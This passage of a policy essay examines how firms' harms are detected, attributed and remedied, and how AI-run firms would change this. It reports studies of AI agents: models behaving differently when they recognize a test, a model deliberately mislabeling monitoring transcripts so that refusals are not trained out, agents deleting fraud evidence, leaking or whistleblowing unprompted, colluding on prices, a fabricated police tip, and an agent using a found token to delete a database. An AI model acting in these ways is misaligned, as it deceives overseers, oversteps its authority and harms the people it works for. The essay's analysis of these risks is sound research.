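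That ruling came fifteen months after the lawsuit began and dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two remaining claims depend on UnitedHealth's insurance documents, which stated that its clinical staff and physicians make coverage decisions. To win, the patients must therefore show what the software did in practice.

In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over more internal records, and later extended the deadline to 29 April. Hilton's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29* reports that the material runs to tens of thousands of documents covering nearly a decade. In August UnitedHealth asked to add a new defense. The *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) shows that expert reports and the request to certify a class were still to come. Nearly three years after the lawsuit began, the court had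 not decided whether nH Predict made coverage decisions.

Political pressure has produced no binding demand either. The Senate report came out in October 2024, and KFF notes that later reports by the health department's inspector general were consistent with it. Two senators then wrote to UnitedHealthcare, CVS and Humana asking for records and explanations, according to *Blumenthal and Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office. A company can answer such a letter without changing how it decides on coverage.

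### What the software hid and what it recorded

Software clearly delayed detection only in Volkswagen's case, where it produced false test results for more than five years. Road tests from the start could have removed most of that delay. In the other two cases, the obstacle was attribution. RealPage's software let landlords use one another's information without contacting each other, and nH Predict made it unclear who had decided to end a patient's care. More complaints from tenants or patients would have shown that many people were unhappy, but they couldn't have established who was responsible.

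Software can also preserve evidence that people would destroy. According to Volkswagen's guilty plea, employees deleted thousands of documents shortly before the scandal became public, but the cheating software was still in every unrepaired car. The code was evidence of what the cars did, but not of which executives had approved it, and German courts are still dealing with that question.

A shared supplier may also make evidence easier to find. If 50 landlords fix prices by telephone, investigators may have to search 50 companies. RealPage's records covered its dealings with all its landlord clients. Potter reports that naviHealth also served Humana, another large insurer, which faces a class action on nearly identical facts. Proof of how nH Predict worked at one insurer could help patients at the other, although each may have used its estimates differently.

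Outsiders benefit from these records only if they can see the relevant ones. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools a system used, and make them available to investigators. In the UnitedHealth case, the court ordered the company to produce documents about how the nH Predict program was designed, used and overseen. It did not require the company to produce the program's source code, rules or underlying data, because it was not persuaded they were relevant to a breach of contract.

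The most useful evidence may be about how naviHealth managed its employees. According to Potter's account of STAT's reporting, internal documents showed that the company set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the days nH Predict had projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline. If that is right, physicians may have signed the decisions while the program largely determined them. Comparing the projected dates with the dates coverage ended, and with what patients' own doctors recommended, would test this directly.

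Volkswagen's is the only case in which we can measure how long the legal stages took after proof was accepted. The EPA acted fifteen days after the admission, and a court approved the main American settlement within fourteen months. In the other two cases, the plaintiffs were using the lawsuits to try to obtain proof. The RealPage litigation ended after four years without producing any, and the UnitedHealth patients are still trying. Faster courts would have helped both sets of plaintiffs, but the patients might also have needed less time in court if each refusal letter had stated how many days of care nH Predict had projected.

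## What automation of firms would do to detection and attribution

At Volkswagen, RealPage's client firms and UnitedHealth, software did part of the work, but people ran the companies. In an automated firm, AI systems make and carry out most of the decisions that employees and managers used to make. The examples so far are small. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions an office shop that an AI agent runs at a profit. No such firm has a timeline of harm like Gree's or DuPont's, so the evidence consists of experiments on how AI agents behave in invented situations and arguments about what would follow if firms relied on such agents.

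### Better records, fewer witnesses

One argument that automation would speed up detection is that AI agents would leave more complete records than people do. Managers often settle things in conversation without writing them down, and employees sometimes destroy records, as when Volkswagen's employees deleted thousands of documents. AI agents work largely by producing text, which a firm can keep. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends logging every agent's actions, intermediate outputs and messages to other agents, so that investigators can reconstruct what led to a failure.

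AI systems could also read every complaint as it came in. Carmakers receive far more complaints about a defect than the regulator does, and software that recognized the pattern after the first twenty could alert them long before an official investigation began. But fast searches also turn up many suspicions that somebody has to check. In one test of an AI investigator, reported in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), the agent examined 60 possible frauds and reached the right verdict in only 39. It often wrote a coherent explanation even when it changed a decision for the worse, so reviewers could not rely on the quality of the explanation to judge whether the verdict was correct.

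These gains would mostly be in private detection, because the firm owns the logs and receives the complaints. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists trade secrecy and copyright among the obstacles to disclosure, and the court in the UnitedHealth case did not order the company to produce its source code. In Mao and colleagues' recall model, a firm that learns of a defect early also has more reason to delay. Automation could therefore make private detection almost immediate and leave public detection as slow as before.

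Outsiders have often relied on employees to detect fraud. Employees accounted for 17 percent of detections in Dyck and colleagues' earlier sample. *AIs as Whistleblowers*, an essay about AI companies, argues that as AI takes over research, staff may no longer know enough about daily operations to recognize misconduct. By the earlier estimate, a fraud that never ended on its own would run for 22.5 quarters before exposure. A rough calculation puts this at about 27 quarters if employees supply 17 percent of the chance of exposure and nobody replaces them. The delay would be longer if auditors and journalists often start from an employee's tip.

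#### Systems that recognize a test

Regulators could test a firm's AI systems directly, but Volkswagen's cheating came to light only through road tests. AI models can also behave differently when they recognize a test, even though nobody programs them to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words. In some transcripts where the model behaved well, the tool indicated that it had recognized a test, although its written reasoning never mentioned one. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers suppressed internal signs of test recognition and the model's rate of blackmail in one scenario rose from 0 to about 7 percent.

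An inspector could do the equivalent of a road test by examining decisions the system made in real use, but would need the firm's logs. There would probably be so many decisions that AI would have to read the logs too, and it might mislabel what it read. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts by whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. In every transcript the other model had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". When told that this label would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86 percent of the time. When told that the opposite label would do so, it was wrong 17 percent of the time. Models from other companies made far fewer errors, but the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models in particular tend to defend. A stricter definition of compliance cut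 Mythos Preview's errors to 7 percent, mostly because it then declined to give a usable label.

### Whether AI agents report their own firm

AI agents might replace employees as informants. They see much of a firm's internal communications and, unlike employees, have no career to lose by reporting. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), 57 to 67 percent of the human whistleblowers suffered retaliation.

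The first widely discussed test was SnitchBench, which the programmer Theo Browne published in May 2025. It gave models an email program and documents showing that an invented drug company was hiding deaths in a clinical trial. One version instructed the models to act boldly in service of values such as integrity and public welfare. *How often do LLMs snitch?* (Willison, 2025) reports that models in this version contacted the government in 77.8 percent of runs and the media in 18.9 percent. Willison attributes the behavior mainly to that instruction.

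Aditya and Gerson gave models no such encouragement in *why did my model do that*. They asked models to make an email to investors as compelling as possible. The company's files showed that its main client, a government agency in Myanmar, was using its product to track ethnic minorities. Kimi K2.5 added a warning to the email in 65 percent of runs, and DeepSeek v3.2 never did.

Rivasseau (2026) tested the opposite kind of instruction in *I must delete the evidence*, prompting 16 models to monitor employees' messages at an invented bank, obey its chief executive and protect its profits. In the scenario, an employee who had found evidence of fraud went to meet the chief executive in the basement, then wrote to a colleague that he was trapped there and bleeding. The chief executive asked the model to delete the employee's messages. Each model was run ten times. The models deleted evidence in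 105 of the 160 runs and tried to get help in 16.

In a scenario from Lynch and colleagues, an agent inside an AI company found that a published safety claim was probably false, and leadership told it to drop the matter. Across 13 models, the agent itself sent confidential information outside the company in 9 of 260 runs. That count excludes indirect leaks. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to email outside auditors, but the email failed to go through. It then gave a hesitant junior employee the evidence and drafted the message she posted.

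| Experiment | Instructions to the agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SnitchBench | Act boldly on its values | Contacted the government in 77.8% of runs |
| Aditya and Gerson | Make the email compelling | Kimi K2.5 warned investors in 65% of runs |
| Lynch and colleagues | Drop the matter, after it raised a concern | Leaked directly in 3% of runs |
| Rivasseau | Obey the chief executive and protect profits | Deleted evidence in 66% of runs, sought help in 10% |

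The models, situations and instructions all differ, so the table can't show how much the instructions alone matter. Lynch and colleagues also searched for scenarios that would produce failures. Maury Shenk, who runs the AI alignment company Ordinary Wisdom, warned in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) that such scenarios can be built to give a particular outcome. None of these percentages predicts how often agents in real firms would report anything.

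But a firm writes the instructions and chooses the model. In Rivasseau's test, GPT-5.2 tried to get help in all ten runs, and Grok 3 deleted the evidence in all ten. Newer models vary as much. When a founder asked for help hiding a payment to himself from investors, DeepSeek V4 altered company records in 20 of 20 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none, according to Lynch and colleagues. A firm with something to hide could pick an obedient model, and AI informants would then be most common in the firms that need them least. Picking such a model would be an easy form of the concealment effort in Black and colleagues' theory of fraud.

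#### False accusations

The experiments provide much less evidence about false reports. When Aditya and Gerson replaced the incriminating file with an ordinary one, Kimi K2.5's warnings fell from 65 percent to zero. That is encouraging, but a harder test would use files that look suspicious for innocent reasons, as real files often do. Reports can also be inaccurate when the wrongdoing is real. When Willison gave two models the same four SnitchBench documents, Claude Opus 4 wrote to the US drug regulator about more than 102 serious adverse events and at least 12 deaths, while o4-mini wrote to the company's own compliance office about 85 events and 7 deaths.

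At least one AI model has made a false report outside an experiment. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) relays an AFP story that an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a fabricated tip about an unsolved homicide. The model was not informing on an employer, but a regulator that invited reports from AI agents would have to expect some fabricated ones.

Even a low error rate could overwhelm a regulator with false reports. Suppose 100 of 10,000 firms are hiding a serious harm. If agents report half of those firms and wrongly report 1 percent of the others, the regulator receives 50 correct reports and 99 false ones. Detection is faster, but the regulator has to begin attribution with accusations that are mostly wrong.

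Developers currently discourage agents from reporting wrongdoing on their own initiative. Anthropic counts unprompted leaking to expose wrongdoing as misaligned behavior in its tests, and OpenAI's rules for its models also forbid unprompted whistleblowing. *AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes giving agents official reporting channels and training them to know when to use them. Reviewers could then measure how reliable the reports are before acting on them. The essay concedes that firms have little reason to adopt a system that might expose them, so a law may have to require it. A hotline where agents can report one another already exists, according to Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026).

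### Proving what the system did

Once someone has noticed a harm, attributing it requires proving what caused it and establishing who is legally responsible. Three features of automated firms could make it harder to determine whether a particular system's decision led to the harm, though the support for each is so far mostly argument rather than empirical evidence.

Automation could make harm harder to detect and attribute partly because many agents would work on the same decision. Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that AI harms often come from interactions among parts that cause no trouble separately. Suppose a patient needs at least 17 days of rehabilitation and the first plan allows 20. One agent cuts two days to meet a budget, and another cuts two because the nursing home is filling up. Either cut alone would be harmless, but together they leave the patient with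 only 16 days. An inspector who tested each agent separately would find nothing wrong.

Frequent model updates also make harm harder to detect and attribute. A firm that updates a model without recording the version creates the same problem General Motors did when it changed its ignition switch but not the part number. If a model normally makes a harmful error in 1 percent of decisions, but one of four versions used equally over the year makes it in 2 percent, the rate for the whole year is 1.25 percent, an increase that is easy to overlook.

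When firms all use a model from the same supplier, investigators have no unaffected group to compare with the people it may have harmed. If every large insurer uses the same model, for example, comparing one insurer's patients with another's will show no difference, however much harm the model does. Robert Kehoe's studies of leaded petrol had the same flaw, because his comparison groups had also been exposed to lead. But proof of a fault in a shared model may help victims at many firms.

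#### Running the decision again

Despite these difficulties, an investigator with the right model version, instructions and inputs can rerun a logged decision, change one fact and see whether the outcome changes, which has never been possible when investigating a human manager.

Aditya and Gerson used this method to find out why Kimi K2.5 warned the investors. Removing the ethically troubling content from the files cut the rate of warnings from 65 to 35 percent, about three times the effect of any other single change. Removing several motives together lowered it to about 3 percent. When they kept the facts the same but changed the addressee, the model warned a company's board in 88 percent of runs but a regulator in only 23 percent, so a general motive to expose wrongdoing doesn't explain its behavior.

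The model's explanations would have misled them, because ethics was not the reason it gave most often. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) found a similar gap in pricing agents. The most collusive of nine models accurately reported its intent to cooperate, but its stated reasoning did not match the structure of its decisions. Reruns are therefore better evidence of a model's reasons than its logged explanations.

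Reruns still have limits. Models choose their words partly at random, and some don't let users turn the randomness off. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that GPT-5 models accept only one setting for it. An investigator therefore has to repeat each decision many times. If a model makes a harmful choice in 10 percent of runs, there is a 12 percent chance that none of twenty reruns will show it. Changing one fact may also change something else about the situation, and the effects of some causes become visible only after others are removed. Aditya and Gerson found that moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden made the warnings noticeably rarer only after they had removed several other motives. When many agents are involved, the investigator must also recreate how the others would have responded.

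Rerunning an automated decision can explain why the system made it, but not whether it caused the injury. A rerun could show that an insurer's system ended a patient's care because of a budget target, but not whether two more weeks of care would have kept the patient alive. For a chemical like PFOA, the slow part was learning what it does to people, and automating DuPont's management would not have made cancers appear sooner. Reruns should save the most time in cases like UnitedHealth's, where the dispute is over what determined a decision, though this has not yet been shown in court.

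### Who answers for it

Even conclusive proof that a company caused harm doesn't settle whether it is legally responsible. Courts usually infer a company's intent from what its people knew and meant. Volkswagen's engineers meant to cheat on emissions tests, but if an AI agent arrives at a similar trick while pursuing a sales target, there may be nobody who meant to break the law.

An AI agent can't take the place of a guilty employee. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes an apparent consensus that AI agents are not legal agents under common law. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) gives the example of a founder who uses a team of AI agents instead of staff and leaves them to work without oversight. If the agents do something that would be a crime for a person, it may be difficult to hold the founder liable.

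Delegation can also make it harder to tell what the person in charge wanted. In *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, Purcell, Köbis and colleagues (2026) used a game in which people told an agent how strongly to put profit ahead of accuracy when reporting dice rolls, without having to ask it to lie. Putting profit first could come at a charity's expense. Earlier experiments found that people request profitable misconduct more readily from AI agents than from other people, and that AI agents comply more readily than people do.

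Some regulators deny that there is a gap. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission has refused to treat AI agents as independent actors. Brinsa argues that responsibility should fall on those who wrote the instructions and granted the authority. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's main database. On Brinsa's view, responsibility would depend on who left the token within the agent's reach.

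Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, legal scholars cited in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), propose treating AI systems as risky agents without intentions. A court would then judge what a system did and how carefully the firm managed it. Where the law already works this way, automation should delay attribution less. For example, Gree's dehumidifiers needed a recall regardless of what the company's managers intended. The delay will be longest under laws that require proof of intent or of an agreement.

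### High prices without an agreement

Pricing shows this problem most clearly. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices against each other in simulated markets. They instructed the models to seek profit and did not mention collusion, but the models quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the instructions raised prices further. Simpler pricing programs had colluded in earlier experiments, but only after long training, and competitors could exploit them. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested whether language models, which avoid these obstacles, would also collude.

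Agents can keep prices high without communicating. Suppose two sellers each earn $100,000 a month at a high price and $60,000 at a competitive one. A seller that undercuts its rival earns $150,000 in the first month, after which the rival matches the cut and both earn $60,000. Undercutting brings in an extra $50,000 once and costs $40,000 every month from then on. Two agents that each work this out will keep their prices high.

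Later experiments suggest that the effect isn't limited to one model or to markets with two sellers. Lee and Park tested nine models in markets with two and three firms. Even the model whose stated reasoning best matched its decisions kept prices above the competitive level in both kinds of market, so reading the agents' reasoning is not enough to prevent collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) objects that most such studies use nearly identical agents in very simple markets, whereas real competitors differ in their models, instructions and information. These differences may make collusion harder to sustain, so the experiments show that collusion is possible but don't establish how common it would be.

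American law forbids competitors to agree on prices, but a firm may generally charge a high price because it expects its competitors to do the same. Landlords using RealPage had contracts with a common supplier, which the tenants' lawyers could call an agreement, but two firms with separate pricing agents might have no connection at all. Investigators might find in the logs that each agent reasoned that a price cut would start a price war, and might prove by rerunning the agents that this reasoning kept prices up. Because a human manager may lawfully reason the same way, investigators could know exactly what raised the price and still have no violation to prosecute. Attribution would then never meet the court's standard of proof, even with better evidence.

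### Proposals for faster attribution

Many proposals try to connect an agent's action with whoever deployed it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that a court can't consider whether someone was negligent until it knows which AI acted and who deployed it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed unique identifiers that link each action to an agent, its user and its developer. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an identifier could connect an agent with the helpers it creates, and show that the same agent has harmed people on several platforms. So identifiers might speed up detection as well as attribution. In November 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to say whether such schemes would work at scale.

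Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a method for tracing agents that don't identify themselves. An authorized investigator plants a distinctive signal in material the agent will read, then asks the company that hosts the underlying model to search its logs from that short period for the signal. The matching log identifies an account. The method needs the host's cooperation, and it can't trace a firm that runs its own model.

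Both proposals would save time mainly with scams, harassment and agents that act for unknown parties. In the asbestos, benzene and UnitedHealth cases, everybody knew which firms to look at. For such harms, complete logs that record the model version would help more, because they make it possible to rerun the model.

Another group of proposals would put duties on the agents themselves. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) examines a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that AI agents should refuse to break the law even when breaking it would benefit the people they work for. An agent that refused would prevent the harm, so there would be no delay in correcting it. If the agent broke the law anyway, a court could compare its action with its duty without first finding a person who intended the result. In Rivasseau's experiment, 4 of the 16 models never deleted evidence, so such refusals are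 technically possible. But if the law forbids only agreements, an agent could follow it perfectly and still keep prices high.

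## What automation of firms would do to mobilization and enforcement

UNEP usually alerts operators to a methane leak within days, but most alerts go unanswered. Proof stops a harm only when someone can impose serious consequences for ignoring it. Volkswagen gave in because it could not sell its new diesels without certificates. Automation would change what firms need from other people and may change what governments need from their citizens.

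### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. States need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and police, and this need has historically pushed them to provide schools and political rights. A government that lives on oil revenue depends less on its citizens' taxes, so it can give them less attention.

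If AI did most of the work, taxes on its profits could replace taxes on wages. Automated police would not refuse orders, and better surveillance could let a government break up protests before they grew. Elections might continue, but politicians would lose less by ignoring voters' needs.

Automation would weaken workers' leverage inside a firm more directly. Suppose a strike stops production worth $1 million a day. If AI systems did 95 percent of that work and could continue without the strikers, the same strike would cost the firm $50,000 a day. Resignations would also matter less. An engineer who quits in protest takes knowledge with them and may attract attention, but a firm can start another copy of an AI agent. Kulveit and colleagues add that socially harmful industries could easily hire competent AI workers. Boycotts would weaken more slowly because they depend on how much money people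 have to spend.

Workers' leverage might rise before it falls. If everything a firm does needs approval from its last ten employees, those ten can stop the whole firm by walking out. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes a simple model in which wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete, and bargaining power could follow the same path.

Strikes and resignations played little part in the case histories, however. American asbestos use fell largely because victims sued and customers switched materials, and carmakers helped to end leaded petrol. Losing the ability to strike would therefore delay mobilization against harms like these only a little. Unresponsive governments would delay it much more, because lawsuits and certificates work only if the state maintains courts and regulators that can overrule a company. Companies can also spend their profits on weakening those bodies,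 as the tobacco industry did for decades.

These two losses would come at different times. Strikes threaten a firm less once it has replaced its own staff, but a state needs its citizens until most of the economy is automated. The first automated firms would therefore operate under governments that still depended on human workers and taxpayers.

#### How much time there is

That interval could be long. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, expect AI's transformative effects to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate the invention of AI methods from product development and adoption, and argue that different factors limit the speed of each. Narayanan's slides, published by the World Bank, compare AI with the electrification of factories, where firms had to reorganize. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organizations to stay in control, and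 more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI. If they are right, firms will keep employees who can strike, resign or talk to a regulator, and legislatures will have time to change the law.

Another objection is that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out. If progress stalled, institutions might never stop needing people.

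Adoption has been fast in at least one industry. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development led by its own model rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. AI developers have the skills and the incentive to automate first, so hospitals and chemical plants will probably take much longer. But an estimate of decades seems too long for firms that sell software.

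Slow adoption also helps only if institutions use the time. British officials took 33 years after the first warning about asbestos to regulate its dust, and then hardly enforced the regulations. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call institutions an important source of stability but say they need serious reforms. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* concedes that AI's social effects three to five years from now are "anyone's guess". The argument that adoption will be slow is a good reason to doubt that governments will soon stop needing people, but a weaker reason to expect mobilization to get faster, because lack of time seldom held it up.

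### Persuasion by firms and by their critics

A firm under pressure to change its conduct can try to change public opinion instead. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how well AI persuades people, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. It moved opinions 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

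The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants could hardly tell when a partner's claims were false. A company that wants to create doubt about a hazard could use such an AI to produce plausible objections faster than scientists could answer them.

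But most of the effect wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Mobilization often takes years, so one conversation would rarely decide its outcome.

Covert persuasion is weaker still. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of an economic policy, but only when the user raised the subject. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points. Part of the difference may reflect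 how seldom users of the covert chatbot raised the subject.

Shopping experiments show a similar pattern. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 55.5 percent of participants chose a sponsored product when they knew the chatbot would promote some products and saw which ones were sponsored. The share was 40.7 percent when the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent. Hiding the intent to persuade seems to reduce a chatbot's influence more than disclosing it does.

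The main limit on open persuasion is getting people to listen. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates receiving a message from accepting it when comparing chatbots with ordinary campaigning. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment spent a median of fourteen minutes talking with a chatbot, and few people will spend that long arguing with a company's chatbot about policy. This may help explain why *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence that the large effects seen in studies have appeared in the real world.

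Complaint handling could be an exception. When a customer contacts a manufacturer because its treadmill injured a child, the firm already has the customer's attention, and a chatbot can argue that the accident was a freak event or the customer's own fault. The effect only has to last until the customer gives up, which may take much less than ten months. None of these experiments tested this, but AI persuasion seems most likely to delay mobilization here, and it would also hide evidence from regulators.

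Complainants can use the same tools. In another of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. A small group of victims could use AI to raise money without paying a fundraising firm, though the effect on giving had disappeared after about four and a half months.

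If both sides use equally good systems, the firm's only remaining advantage is that it has more money to reach people. The companies that supply the models would also gain influence, because they could decide which positions people can use their models to argue for. This influence would matter most when the supplier was itself the firm accused of harm.

### More complaints than anyone can read

AI also makes complaining easier. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) looked for AI-assisted writing in 687,241 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) from January 2022 to August 2024. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) cites observational and experimental work by Sang and Bae, who found that consumers increasingly draft complaints with ChatGPT and that the language of these complaints is measurably different.

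Large numbers of complaints can put pressure on a firm. According to the lawsuit against UnitedHealth, only about 20 of every 10,000 refusals of care led to an appeal. If software that drafted appeals raised that number to 2,000, the success rate would probably fall, because people with weaker cases would appeal too. But even if only half succeeded, 1,000 patients would get their care back instead of 18, and refusing care without good reason would become expensive for the firm.

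Whether an agency can handle the extra complaints depends on what it does with them. The CFPB forwards them to the companies concerned, so much of the extra work falls on those companies, which can automate their replies. An agency that decides every case itself has more trouble keeping up. Suppose it can decide 1,000 cases a month and used to receive 900. If AI-written complaints raise the number to 1,500, the backlog grows by 500 a month. After a year, 6,000 people are waiting, and a new complainant has to wait six months for a decision. If the agency then buys software that doubles its capacity, it needs another year to clear the backlog. Agencies that have to consider public comments on a proposed rule face the same problem, and a firm that wants to delay the rule can generate comments as easily as its critics can.

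*From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* trains a model to predict which complaints to the CFPB will end in a payment. An agency could use these predictions to decide which complaints to read first. But the model is trained on what companies agreed to pay, not what they owed, so it could rank a complaint low because firms have always refused to pay for that kind.

The wording of a complaint may also distort decisions. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) examines arbitrariness when AI systems decide complaints against banks. It rates features of each complaint's writing, including the amount of documentation mentioned, the severity of the loss described and how clearly it alleges an error by the bank. If such features can change the remedy when the facts are the same, people with better writing software will win more often, and the losers will have good grounds for appeal. Those appeals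 could then take up the time saved on the first decision.

Public bodies already use AI in the earlier stages, for example to process reports of side effects and to find methane leaks. Neither example shows that AI shortens the wait between proof and a binding demand. To show that, an agency would have to compare the number of days from a complete complaint to a final decision before and after it introduced AI, and count how many decisions were later reversed.

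Automation may speed up court cases less, because much of the time they take is spent waiting. Software could sort the tens of thousands of documents in the UnitedHealth case within days, but the court didn't order the company to hand over more of its records until 28 months after the patients sued.

### Fast repairs and slow hearings

Once a firm faces a binding demand, automation could make the repair very quick. If an insurer's system ends care too early because of a budget target, the insurer can remove the target for every patient on the same day. By contrast, Gree had to persuade the owners of 2.2 million dehumidifiers to stop using them. Machines that run on shared software fall in between. Liu notes that once the physical obstacles to using robots are overcome, improvements could spread through software updates faster than specialized regulators can adjust. A new fault could spread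 the same way.

An update may not fix the problem. Volkswagen's 2014 software update left its cars' emissions too high. Updates are also easier to undo than physical remedies such as throwing away a dangerous dehumidifier. An insurer can restore a budget target as quickly as it removed it, so regulators would have to keep testing after the repair. An update also does nothing about contaminated water or patients who have already gone without care.

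People still have to hold hearings, decide appeals and review doubtful cases, and human review can fall far behind automated detection. At the AI company Anthropic, according to Pistillo and colleagues, software flags roughly 100,000 records of AI activity each week as possibly harmful, and people review about 50 of them. At that pace, reviewing one week's flags would take about 38 years. Most flags may not need human review, but a law that required a human decision on every one would create a very large backlog.

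Companies have a strong reason to remove steps that depend on people. Anthropic reports that its model spends about 80 percent of its work sessions waiting for people. Even a model that worked instantly would shorten those sessions by only about 20 percent, so further gains have to come from involving people less.

Courts shouldn't simply follow that example, because a hearing lets an accused firm challenge the evidence. That chance matters more if AI agents produce false accusations. But some delays protect no one. Kapoor and colleagues make this point about clinical trials, which would limit how quickly AI could cure diseases. After identifying this bottleneck, they ask which parts of testing could safely go faster.

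Temporary orders may be one answer to slow enforcement. Stopping sales of a car during an appeal can cost the manufacturer a lot of money even if it wins. Changing a setting in an insurer's software may cost much less, and the insurer can change it back if it wins. A court could therefore order the change early and hold the full hearing afterwards. The harm would stop sooner, even though the hearing would take just as long. Harris similarly recommended small, reversible steps against diesel exhaust.

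### Deterrence when no manager decided

Two Gree USA executives went to prison for failing to report a hazard. The threat of prison can make other managers report sooner, but it has no effect on an AI agent. For now, even the most automated companies have people who can be prosecuted, since Pistillo and colleagues find that people at AI developers still make the consequential decisions. If that changes, and the law doesn't hold owners personally responsible, enforcement will have to rely mostly on fines.

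Fines might influence AI agents more predictably than they influence people. In the calculation for DuPont, polluting is profitable as long as the chance of getting caught is below 19 percent. An agent that cared only about profit would pollute at 18 percent and stop at 20. A manager might refuse at 5 percent because of conscience or fear of prison, or carry on at 50 percent because they don't believe the evidence. If profit-maximizing agents ran firms, a fine slightly too small would deter almost none of them, and raising it a little would deter nearly all. Real agents are less consistent, and some refuse to break the law however profitable it is.

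Agents might also admit mistakes sooner. A manager who approved a dangerous product has a career and reputation to protect, so they may put off admitting the mistake even after delay has stopped being profitable for the firm. An agent has no such reason to defend an earlier decision unless its instructions or training give it one.

Fines deter only firms that can pay them, a limit economists call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a firm can earn $10 million from harmful conduct and has a 50 percent chance of a $30 million fine. The expected fine is $15 million, so the conduct is unprofitable on average. Now suppose the owners have taken the profits out, the firm holds only $4 million, and starting a replacement costs $1 million. The owners then lose at most $5 million if the firm is caught, so their expected loss is at most $2.5 million and the conduct becomes profitable.

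A firm can try to escape enforcement by closing and moving its business to a new company. When people run the firm, this usually means losing experienced staff and working relationships. The owners of an automated firm could copy its models, instructions and data to a new company within a day. Regulators might then win a case against an empty company while the same system kept running elsewhere, and they could have to bring a new case each time the owners moved it.

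This danger is greatest for firms that own little besides software. DuPont could not have moved a chemical plant overnight, and a health insurer needs a license and financial reserves. Lawmakers could similarly require automated firms to carry insurance or deposit money before they operate. They could also apply court orders to the system itself, so that a ban would still cover the model and its instructions after they were copied to the new company. That would require a way to recognize the copy, which is another use for the proposed agent identifiers.

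### An illustrative calculation

The numbers below are invented to show how these changes could combine. They start from the earlier example, in which correction takes 20 years.

| Stage | Before automation | After automation | Possible reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 8 years | 1 year | Software reads complaints and logs |
| Attribution | 4 years | 6 years | Many agents, frequent updates, disputes over intent |
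| Mobilization | 5 years | 7 years | Less leverage for workers, longer queues |
| Enforcement | 3 years | 2 years | Quick updates, but slow appeals |
| Total | 20 years | 16 years | |

Correction takes 16 years instead of 20. But if automated firms also cause harm at three times the rate, perhaps because one faulty model serves many customers at once, total harm is 2.4 times as large (3 × 16 / 20). This assumes harm continues at a constant rate from the first day until the remedy. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different results.

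| Assumption | Time to remedy | Total harm compared with before |
|---|---|---|
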